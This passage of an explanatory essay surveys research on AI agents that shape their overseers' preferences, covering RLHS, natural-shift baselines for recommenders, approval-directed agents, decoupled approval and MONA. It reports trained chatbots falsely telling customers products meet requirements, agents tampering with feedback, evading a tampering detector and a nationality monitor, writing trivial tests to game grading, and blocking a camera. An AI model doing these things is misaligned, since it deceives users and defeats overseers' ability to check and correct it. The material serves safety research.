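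They also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation has to look. If it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^{N+1} × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and +1, the limit is 18 when N = 0 (ordinary RLHF), about 6.3 when N = 10, and about 0.09 when N = 50. The theorem built on this assumes that preferences are fixed and that the rater is more likely to choose the better option when the difference between the options is larger.

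### What happened in the shop

To train a chatbot this way, Liang and colleagues generate a scenario in which a customer has a requirement. The chatbot advises the customer, who then chooses an option or leaves, and the world model simulates the result. An evaluator sees the conversations and results of two such services and picks the better one. Standard training methods then adjust the chatbot to match the evaluator's choices.

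The scenarios covered online shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. Each offered three options with a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer could not. Some features were unspecified, so sometimes even the chatbot didn't know the answer. Each task had 11,000 comparisons for training and validation. The chatbots were small models from Meta's Llama family, and a larger Llama model simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. In a check on ten scenarios, the larger model's preferences matched the human majority's every time, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time.

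Liang and colleagues measured *true utility* against the customer's requirement. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

In the shopping task, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the hindsight, satisfaction was 0.49 and true utility was +0.12. Simulated hindsight left customers slightly better off than if they had bought nothing, whereas immediate ratings left them worse off.

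Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, then asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

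| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Most training data would contain the kind of verdict in the first row, where the two chatbots are almost indistinguishable. The difference appears only after people learn what they bought, which is good evidence that waiting for the facts can improve a verdict. But the setting was favourable. The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, the session took about five minutes, and a single fact settled whether the purchase had been good.

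In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later measured how often the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told customers that the cheapest item had the feature they wanted. Before training, it did so in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature and in 11.8% of cases where it had been told the feature was missing. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those beliefs had changed much less than what it told customers, so it hadn't become as confused about the products as its claims suggested.

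Hindsight can also miss things, as a failure case in *RLHS* shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. It met the requirement, so the simulated outcome gave no cause for complaint, and the customer never found out about the cheaper model. This happened under what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, where evaluators see limited information about the outcome. They also tested *oracle* hindsight, where evaluators see everything, but real customers rarely have that much information. Alice would be in the same position as this customer after six months of fast food.

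### Late facts and changed values

An overseer's later verdict may reflect consequences they have since seen, or influence the agent has since had on them. A rule that simply prefers later judgement doesn't distinguish between the two. *RLHS* addresses the first. Its model keeps the user's preferences, θ, fixed, so it can't represent an agent that changes what the user wants.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might leave the facts alone but pressure the person, without their noticing, into thinking economic needs should come before protecting the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

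Suppose this person judges the assistant a year later, after the forest is gone. If it misled them about the land, they can learn about the species and withdraw their approval. If it misstated their position, they can read the comment and object. But if it changed what they care about, they can know exactly what was lost and still approve. Suppose the development brings benefits worth 4, and they would originally have scored the loss of the forest at −6, for a total of −2. If the assistant has brought them to care a third as much about the forest, they score the loss at −2 and the total is +2. A perfect simulation would show the same buildings and missing trees in both cases, so it can't remove the change in their verdict.

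The safeguard in *RLHS* wouldn't help with this either. It withholds the conversation from the world model, but the evaluator still reads the conversation before giving a rating. If the conversation has changed the evaluator's values, the rating will reflect the new values as well as the accurate facts.

The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers gave each customer a requirement that the conversation couldn't change. The method in *RLHS* therefore used later facts to judge the outcome by what the customer had wanted before talking to the chatbot. Someone who favours the overseer's earlier judgement can accept every result in the table, and could even use the method to correct a record that rested on bad forecasts.

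Fixed requirements share a weakness with the overseer's earlier judgement, because both can count a reasonable change of mind as a failure. Suppose an honest chatbot explains that 8K makes no visible difference in a small room, and the customer happily buys a cheaper 4K set. True utility would be −1, because the purchase fails the original requirement. To count this as a success, the developers would have to judge the purchase by the customer's new preference, and a dishonest chatbot could then benefit from the same rule. *Constructive Alignment* makes the general point that satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want.

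Bob's case falls between the two. His conversion is largely a change in beliefs, so in principle hindsight should help. But while the television buyer learns the truth as soon as the set is switched on, a conspiracy theorist like Bob may never learn it, because he can fit most events into the theory. In that case, an accurate simulation of his future would show him still convinced.

### Regret in real conversations

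In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used a tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, hand over their value judgements, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

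In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than the baseline. This is consistent with immediate approval being a poor guide, though Sharma and colleagues note that it might also reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users did after the conversation.

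They did find a few cases where the harm seemed to have happened. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A later verdict would have caught these cases, which an immediate rating might have missed. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed and acted on them. A later verdict would help in these cases only if the users had since begun to doubt the theories. Regret is useful evidence, but a lack of regret can mean either that the advice was good or that the AI's influence has lasted.

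### Waiting before asking

One possible reply to the carte blanche objection is to make the agent leave the overseer alone for a while before collecting the verdict. In Bob's case, this removes the system's incentive to convert him. Suppose the system has five steps but must do nothing on the last one, so that Bob returns to his natural outlook before he judges. Showing him conspiracy theories at the first four steps then scores 4 × (−100) + 10 = −390, while leaving him alone throughout scores +50.

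Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so the same rule works against her. After a step without nudges she is tired again, and the tired Diana scores every nudge at −100, so the trainer would learn not to nudge her. Waiting removes the agent's influence, whether it is the kind she would have been grateful for or the kind Bob needed protection against.

There is also no obvious time to stop waiting. Someone might approve of a choice after a day, regret it after a year and be glad of it after ten. Carroll and colleagues cite Parfit's point that every evaluation of a life comes from some particular time within it, so the last verdict developers collect is also a view from one moment. They also discuss the philosopher Krister Bykvist's 2006 argument that people making such choices should consider how the people they could become would evaluate their lives. Carroll and colleagues reply that this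 means trusting those future selves, which is questionable if something has unduly influenced them.

Waiting for Alice's later verdict may not help, because nothing in her story brings back the worries that her assistant soothed away. If she falls ill, hindsight may change her mind, but only if she still cares about her health. Otherwise, she could be fully informed and still sincerely rate the assistant five out of five.

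## Judging by the preferences the overseer would have had without the agent

Alice's tastes would have changed over six months even without an AI assistant. A friend might have taught her to cook, or she might have grown tired of salads. An assistant that keeps to her first request ignores such changes, while one that is judged only by her final opinion can influence that opinion. The alternative is to work out what Alice would want by now if she had never used the assistant, and to judge its actions by that.

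Medical researchers do something similar when they test a drug. Patients often recover without treatment, so comparing patients only with their own condition on the first day in hospital would attribute natural recoveries to the drug. Researchers instead compare treated patients with similar patients who didn't get the drug. In the same way, a no-agent baseline separates the changes that would have happened to Alice anyway from those the assistant caused. The assistant can't influence this baseline, because it is defined by how Alice would have changed if she had never met the assistant.

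Carroll and colleagues include this idea among their eight objectives as the *natural-shifts reward*. The agent should follow the policy π with the largest value of

E_π [ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t under that policy. The step's score is the average of the scores the person would give it in each state they might have reached by then, weighted by these probabilities.

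This objective differs most clearly from the initial-reward objective when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural outlook after one step. The first of the five steps is therefore scored by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, and the other four by his natural preferences.

| Policy | Judged by Bob at the start | Judged by Bob left alone |
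|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracies at all five steps | 5 × 100 = +500 | 100 + 4 × (−100) = −300 |
| Show them once, then do nothing | 100 + 4 × (−100) = −300 | 100 + 4 × 10 = +140 |
| Do nothing at all five steps | 5 × (−100) = −500 | −100 + 4 × 10 = −60 |

By his starting preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, but by the preferences he would have had without the agent, it is to show him one more and then stop, so he regains his natural outlook one step later than he would have alone. The therapy client who would eventually have questioned an unhealthy way of thinking also benefits, because the chatbot would stop encouraging it at about the time the client would have begun to doubt it.

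### Forecasting a change before it happens

This rule requires estimating what Bob would have wanted without the agent, since nobody can observe that directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this for feeds and other recommenders. It is early work, and they tested the method only on simulated users.

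In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, the vector uₜ, and each item of content is another vector, xₜ. The user's engagement with an item is the dot product of the two, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the entries stand for gardening and politics. A user with preferences (0.9, 0.1) has an engagement of 0.9 with a gardening video, (1, 0), and 0.1 with a political one, (0, 1). If the user's preferences change to (0.1, 0.9), the two values swap. A recommender that caused this change and switched from showing only gardening to showing only politics would keep its engagement score at 0.9, so the change in the user's preferences can't be detected from engagement alone.

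At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The platform sees slates and choices but never preferences. To infer them, Carroll and colleagues assume a known rule for how people choose, in which the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with the engagement it offers. They then train a model on logs from past recommenders:

1. The model takes in a user's slates and choices up to time t.
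2. It outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at time t + 1.
3. The choice rule turns that distribution and the next slate into a probability for each item.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the items users really chose become more probable.

To forecast the effects of an untried recommender, researchers let it pick a slate of items, simulate the user's choice, add both to the user's history, and repeat. Averaging many runs shows how users' preferences would probably change, without testing the system on real users.

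Earlier recommenders have influenced people who are already on a platform, so a forecast that started from their current preferences would treat the effects of that influence as the users' own preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another model to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

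In the simulation, the forecasts of users' next preferences were almost as accurate as exact calculations based on the true rules of preference change. The reconstructions of alternative histories were somewhat less accurate. A mildly wrong choice rule did little damage, and a badly wrong one did more. A real platform can observe the model's errors in predicting choices, and in the simulation these errors were a useful sign that the choice rule was wrong. But different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, and then clicks alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

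The test was also easier because half the logs came from a recommender that showed an even spread of content 80% of the time, close to the baseline the model later had to forecast. Carroll and colleagues expect that real logs would cover many recommenders. But if nearly all those recommenders had optimized for engagement, the model would have little evidence about how people change under recommenders that don't.

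### Distance from a safe shift

Forecasting a change in preferences doesn't tell a designer whether to worry about it. Carroll and colleagues choose some changes they are willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, and flag any recommender whose effects are far from these, without trying to define harmful changes. The list is deliberately incomplete, so the method will sometimes flag a change that is harmless or even welcome.

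They measure the distance between the preferences a recommender π induces and the safe ones as

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose from π's slate. The first term is the engagement the user gets from that item. The second is what they would have got from the same item if their preferences had followed the safe path. A large D means that people are enjoying things their safe selves would not have enjoyed.

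They use two baselines for u^safe. The first, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences, u₀, kept fixed. The second is the path the preferences would take under a recommender that picks content at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*.

Both distances then go into training as penalties. The recommender maximises

total engagement − ν₁ D(u^π, u₀) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^random)

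where ν₁ and ν₂ set how heavily each distance counts. Because each distance itself contains the engagement term, the whole expression rearranges into

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × (engagement by present preferences) + ν₁ × (engagement by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement by preferences under the random recommender)

In the experiments, the three parts had equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. So the method, which looks like a penalty for changing the user, amounts to averaging three judgements: one by the user's preferences at each moment, one by their preferences at the start, and one by the preferences they would have had without the agent.

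This also means that D is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a feed of cookery videos gradually makes someone lose interest in gardening, but they like cookery as much as they would have without the feed. D is then zero, because the items they chose include no gardening videos. D can also be negative, when the items suit the safe preferences better than the present preferences.

### Users on a circle

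To test the method, Carroll and colleagues needed users whose true preferences they could look up. They represented preferences and content as points on a circle. Engagement with an item is 1 if the item lies in the same direction as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them, and −1 if it is in the opposite direction. The users started out clustered around 130°.

Carroll and colleagues adapted their model of how the simulated users change from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, and they expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose more consistently at two points on the circle, slightly more at 80° and much more at 270°. Consistent users are easier to serve, so preferences drift towards both points, and a recommender can get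 the most engagement from users at 270°.

With random content, most users' preferences drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove them in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one small region. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement had the same kind of effect, but a much smaller one.

Once the long-horizon system has moved a user from 130° to 270°, an item at 270° gives an engagement of 1, the maximum. The same item scores about −0.77 by the user's initial preferences and about −0.98 by the preferences of someone who had drifted to 80°, so both safe versions of the user would strongly dislike it.

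Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up to give a recommender an incentive to manipulate, and they note that not every real setting will provide one. The experiment therefore shows only whether the penalty works when there is manipulation to penalise, not how often recommenders manipulate.

### What the penalty traded

The table gives the total engagement for each recommender, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. In these runs, training and scoring both used the true rules of preference change.

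| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement as users felt it from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. It raised the recommender's score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, and its score by the random-recommender baseline from −1.09 to 4.57. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. A company that earns money from engagement might disagree, although the penalised system's engagement was only about 8% below that of the unpenalised short-sighted one.

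The rise in the sum is limited evidence, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it. The plots of users' preferences are better evidence, since they show preferences ending up closer to both safe paths. But they don't isolate the value of the natural baseline, because the training applied both baselines together. The penalised long-horizon system scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by the preferences they had at the time (5.28). Its distance from the initial preferences was therefore −0.93, and the objective rewarded it for serving users' old tastes better than their current ones. That leans towards lock-in, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

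A weighted penalty also discourages an agent from changing people without ruling it out, so the agent may still do it if the gain is large enough. Suppose the same three judges, with equal weights, score the system that can convert Bob. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −300 at the first step, because all three judges dislike it. At each later step it scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while doing nothing scores +30 at every step, so the system leaves him alone. But if the converted Bob were more enthusiastic and rated each showing at +300, each later step would score +100. Over six steps, converting him would score 200 and leaving him alone 180, so the system would convert him even though the other two judges object as strongly as before.

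A real platform would not know the true rules of preference change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training using only the learned model. The penalised long-horizon recommender then reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. The learned model also ranked the penalised system higher, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17. Against the random-recommender baseline, it estimated the unpenalised system's score at +1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A designer who looked only at that estimate could have concluded that the system was harmless, because the model substantially underestimated how far the system had moved users' preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

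### What would have been there instead

Carroll and colleagues ideally wanted "natural" to describe how someone's preferences would develop if they were omniscient, had access to all content, and had full control over what they consumed. No such person exists to provide data, so random content is used as a stand-in. Random slates remove the recommender's power to choose, but they don't give that power to the user, who has even less say than someone with a search box.

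In the simulation, content was spread evenly around the circle. Real catalogues are uneven, and a random feed would have the same mix as the catalogue. If a fifth of the uploads were gambling promotions, a fifth of the "natural" feed would be too. People also tailor their content to what existing recommenders promote, so the catalogue already reflects the influence that the baseline is supposed to exclude.

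The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people can close the app. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a social network in which some users follow a fixed pattern of consumption and others adaptively reduce their use of the platform to control how far their opinions drift. The model is theoretical, but it raises the practical question of what baseline to use for someone who notices that a feed is changing them and might leave it. The preferences they would then develop depend on what they do with the time.

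Choosing a baseline is harder still for an assistant like Alice's. Without it, she might have asked a doctor, used a search engine, done nothing, or signed up for a rival company's assistant. If the rival would have soothed her worries just as effectively, then by that baseline her own assistant made no difference to her. If ten companies sold similar assistants and each compared its product with a world containing the other nine, all ten could truthfully report almost no influence. To avoid this, the baseline would have to be a world without any such assistants, which is much harder to estimate.

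Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing can be hard to define in practice, but argue that the idea is still useful for theoretical analysis. Where it is especially hard to define, they recommend more caution about the agent's influence. That seems sensible advice for a designer, but it leaves open whose judgement should count in those cases.

### When the baseline itself calls for influence

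The natural-shifts objective can reward the agent for changing someone even when we know exactly what that person would have wanted without the agent. Derek wants to be a poet, and if his assistant left him alone, he would keep wanting this but do nothing about it. The objective therefore evaluates every step by his desire to be a poet, and the best policy is again to push him into a life he will hate. Whenever a person's preferences would have stayed the same without the agent, this objective is identical to the initial-reward objective and has the same faults.

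The clickbait example has the same problem. A reader who saw only ordinary news would still trust the site, and a reader who trusts the site rates clickbait above ordinary news. So the policy that scores best under the baseline shows clickbait at every step, even though the real reader lost trust in the site after the first few headlines. The agent can't influence the judge, so the judge also learns nothing from what the agent has done. Path-specific objectives, which leave the agent's effect on the judge out of what it maximises, can use a similar baseline.

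Averaging over the states a person might have reached creates a further difficulty. Suppose that Bob, left alone, has a 40% chance of being a conspiracy theorist by next month because of his friends. Next month, showing him a conspiracy theory scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100) = −20, and doing nothing scores 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 10 = −34. Showing it is therefore the better action even if Bob is still a sceptic, because the formula uses the probability of each state without the agent and ignores his actual state. At a 30% chance, doing nothing would score higher, with −23 against −40.

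A baseline tailored to Bob's own history would make this mistake less often, but a moral problem would remain even if its predictions were certain. If his friends were definitely going to convert him next month, the objective would let the system convert him itself once the month was up. "He would have ended up there anyway" is a weak defence for a person who misleads someone, and it seems no better for a machine.

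### Help that goes beyond the baseline

People also seek help because they don't like where they are heading on their own. Left alone, Diana stays tired on her couch, so under this objective the personal trainer never nudges her. If a tutor teaches a pupil to enjoy mathematics, the dislike the pupil would have kept without the tutor is a poor basis for judging the tutoring. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They conclude that using an objective based on natural change means giving up on helping people do better than they would have done alone.

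The comparison with a drug trial fails because researchers use untreated patients only to measure what difference the drug made. They don't need those patients to judge whether the difference is good, since everyone already agrees that recovering is better than staying ill. The natural-shifts objective uses the person as they would have been without the agent both to measure the change and to judge it. This is reasonable for measuring the change, but a person who never had the experience is not obviously the right one to say whether it was worthwhile.

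An agent can also treat the baseline as a limit on what it does, while the person's real preferences determine the score. Carroll and colleagues call this *constrained real-time reward*. The agent maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment, judged by their preferences at that moment, but it may only use policies that give every sequence of cognitive states the same probability as under π_noop. This protects Derek, because pushing him into poetry would change him, and it also protects the news reader. Diana still gets no nudges. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is doing nothing. Anything that teaches, comforts or persuades someone would break it, which is why *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the size and speed of such changes instead of forbidding them.

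Carroll and colleagues made a more modest claim in the recommender paper, presenting safe shifts mainly as a way to flag systems for a person to investigate before release. Used this way, the baseline doesn't have to reflect what is good for anyone. A team could compare several baselines, such as a random feed and a feed in date order, and look most closely at any change that was large compared with all of them. The loss of helpful influence also matters less, since an investigator can clear a tutor that a formula would have penalised.

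### From simulated users to real ones

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They sorted earlier attempts to estimate the effects of recommenders into three kinds: analyses of existing logs, simulations with hand-written rules for how users change, and experiments on real users. Their method improves on the second kind by learning the rules from data. Only an experiment can create an actual no-agent group, for instance by giving randomly chosen users a feed without personalised ranking for several months.

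Such an experiment still has to measure preferences, which can't be observed directly. The recommender method infers them by assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people do in one fixed situation. For example, a platform could offer both groups the same menu of articles and see whether their choices differ. This avoids assuming that rule, but it would miss any change in preferences that didn't affect choices from that menu.

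A comparison of groups also describes a population, so it might show that a feed made 5% more people believe a conspiracy theory, but Bob couldn't learn from it whether he was one of them. The study of real Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot, so it couldn't show what the users would otherwise have believed.

Members of the comparison group also pick up opinions from friends who use the ordinary feed. The resulting error may be small for a single new product, but it could become large for AI assistants in general, especially if models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes. Someone who never uses an assistant will still read articles that assistants helped to write and talk to people who rely on assistants every day.

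## Scoring one action at a time so that later approval earns nothing

Judging the assistant by what Alice would have wanted without it requires a forecast. Developers can avoid the forecast by having Alice judge the assistant as she is, and setting up the training so that the assistant gains nothing by changing how she will judge it later. Her rating of today's action trains today's behaviour, and tomorrow's rating has no effect on that behaviour.

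Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014 under the name *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead picks the action most likely to bring about some outcome. If the outcome is "Alice is satisfied", one way to achieve it is to change Alice. An approval-directed agent does only what Alice would approve of now, so if she would object to being made easier to please, it has no reason to try.

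Under this approach, the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so it can't use a plan whose merits the overseer doesn't see. Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An overseer who rates carelessly would get a careless agent, which is better than an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal with all its ability.

### Flattery over two days

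Suppose Alice's assistant talks to her today and tomorrow, and each day it can be honest or flattering. Today she rates an honest reply 6 and a flattering one 4. If the assistant flatters her today, she will come to prefer flattery, and tomorrow she will rate an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 9. If it is honest today, her ratings tomorrow will still be 6 and 4.

| Today | Tomorrow | Today's rating | Tomorrow's rating | Total |
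|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Honest | Flattering | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Flattering | Honest | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 4 | 9 | 13 |

An assistant trained on the total flatters Alice on both days, because it loses 2 points today but gains 3 tomorrow. If training scores each day alone, the assistant is honest today, because honesty scores 6 and flattery scores 4. Alice's tastes are then unchanged tomorrow, so honesty scores higher again. The total is 12 instead of 13, and the assistant could only have earned the extra point by changing her tastes.

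The example works because Alice rates flattery below honesty today. If she liked flattery straight away and rated it 7, scoring one action at a time would favour flattery too. The same would happen if somebody else had already given her a taste for flattery, since she would then rate it 9 and honesty 7. Scoring one action at a time removes the reward for changing Alice, but the assistant will still serve whatever tastes she has when it acts.

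An agent scored one action at a time would have no reason to prepare for later if ratings covered only immediate effects. Suppose an assistant spends today collecting Alice's medical records so that it can plan her diet next month. Alice gets nothing from this today, and next month's ratings will not count towards today's score. The overseer therefore has to give the assistant credit now for work they expect to be useful later. The agent can still carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see at each step why that step helps.

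### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

An agent that cares only about its present rating may still tamper with that rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is about how to train agents that can interfere with every feedback channel.

Suppose an agent can work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. The button adds 10 to the next rating the overseer gives. If the overseer rates each action after the agent takes it, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so training teaches the agent to press the button.

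*Decoupled approval* breaks this link. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on the answer. If the policy presses the button half the time, working is rated 1 + 5 = 6 on average and pressing the button is rated 0 + 5 = 5. The button inflates both ratings by the same amount, so working still scores 1 higher.

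In symbols, let s be the present state, k the action the agent asks about and s′ the state that follows from the action it takes. The observed rating is

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ is the overseer's true rating and c is the corruption. Since the agent draws k separately from the action that leads to s′, the corruption carries no information about k. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as it would be with no corruption at all.

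The experiment used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Feedback reaches the agent through a pair of blocks, with the distance between them encoding the rating, so the agent can change its rating by pushing or throwing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
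|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Most of the drop in tampering came with one-step approval, and decoupling accounted for the rest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter horizon, because the ordinary agent also learned from rewards instead of approval. A second pair of agents, built on a different learning algorithm, showed the same pattern more weakly. Their tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

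The one-step agent without decoupling tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. The agent with the tampering penalty did worse because it learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The ratings in this experiment came from a network, not from people. Uesato and colleagues had already trained it on the true rewards, so its ratings always identified the best action and its judgement never changed.

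The proof also assumes that corruption raises every rating equally. Flattery would violate this assumption if it made Alice rate flattery in particular more highly, rather than making her more generous about everything. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings in this way *self-aggrandizing*, and they say the assumption is too strong to hold in many real settings.

Converting Bob is an action of this kind. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories with probability p, and after each step he rates a separately drawn action. If the system has just converted him, he gives +100 to showing conspiracy theories and −100 to doing nothing. Otherwise he gives −100 to showing them and +10 to doing nothing. On average, showing them scores 200p − 100 and doing nothing scores 10 − 110p. Doing nothing scores higher as long as p is below about 35%. Above that, showing them scores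 higher, so training increases p, which widens the gap. Decoupling therefore protects Bob when the system rarely shows him conspiracy theories to begin with. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling gives similar protection in general when the policy seldom picks self-aggrandizing actions, but they don't prove it.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted rater

The most developed version of this position comes from a team at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine what they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. At step i, in state sᵢ, a MONA agent instead learns to choose the action aᵢ with the largest value of

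r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The developers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train as usual.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might make Alice easier to please today to get better ratings tomorrow. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. They point out that it therefore still has an incentive to mislead the person rating it now. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model could pursue a hack for reasons that didn't come from its reinforcement learning, such as a character that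 developers have instilled in it.

In the test-driven development study, a language model from Google's Gemini family wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem well. The code's grade was the fraction of the tests it passed, and the tests' grade counted a tenth as much.

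In one problem, the model has to write a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. Suppose it first writes ten correct tests, all of them isosceles triangles. A program that always answers "true" passes every test, so the model earns 0.1 for the tests and 1 for the code, a total of 1.1. If the tests are varied and the model's code passes seven of them, the total is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Ordinary training therefore favours the useless tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn the same grade in the first step, and the result of the second step doesn't affect that grade.

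As expected, models given ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, and their measured score rose while their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote code that did better on the separate tests. These results come from ten training runs of each method. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve. They think this instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

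In another study, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

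The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

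The last study used a 4×4 grid with two boxes, where the agent is meant to push only one into a hole. A camera pointing at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

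### What the rater's foresight can't supply

A MONA agent learns from the overseer's opinion of what will help later, not from what happens, so it can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game developed. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because the overseer would mark it down.

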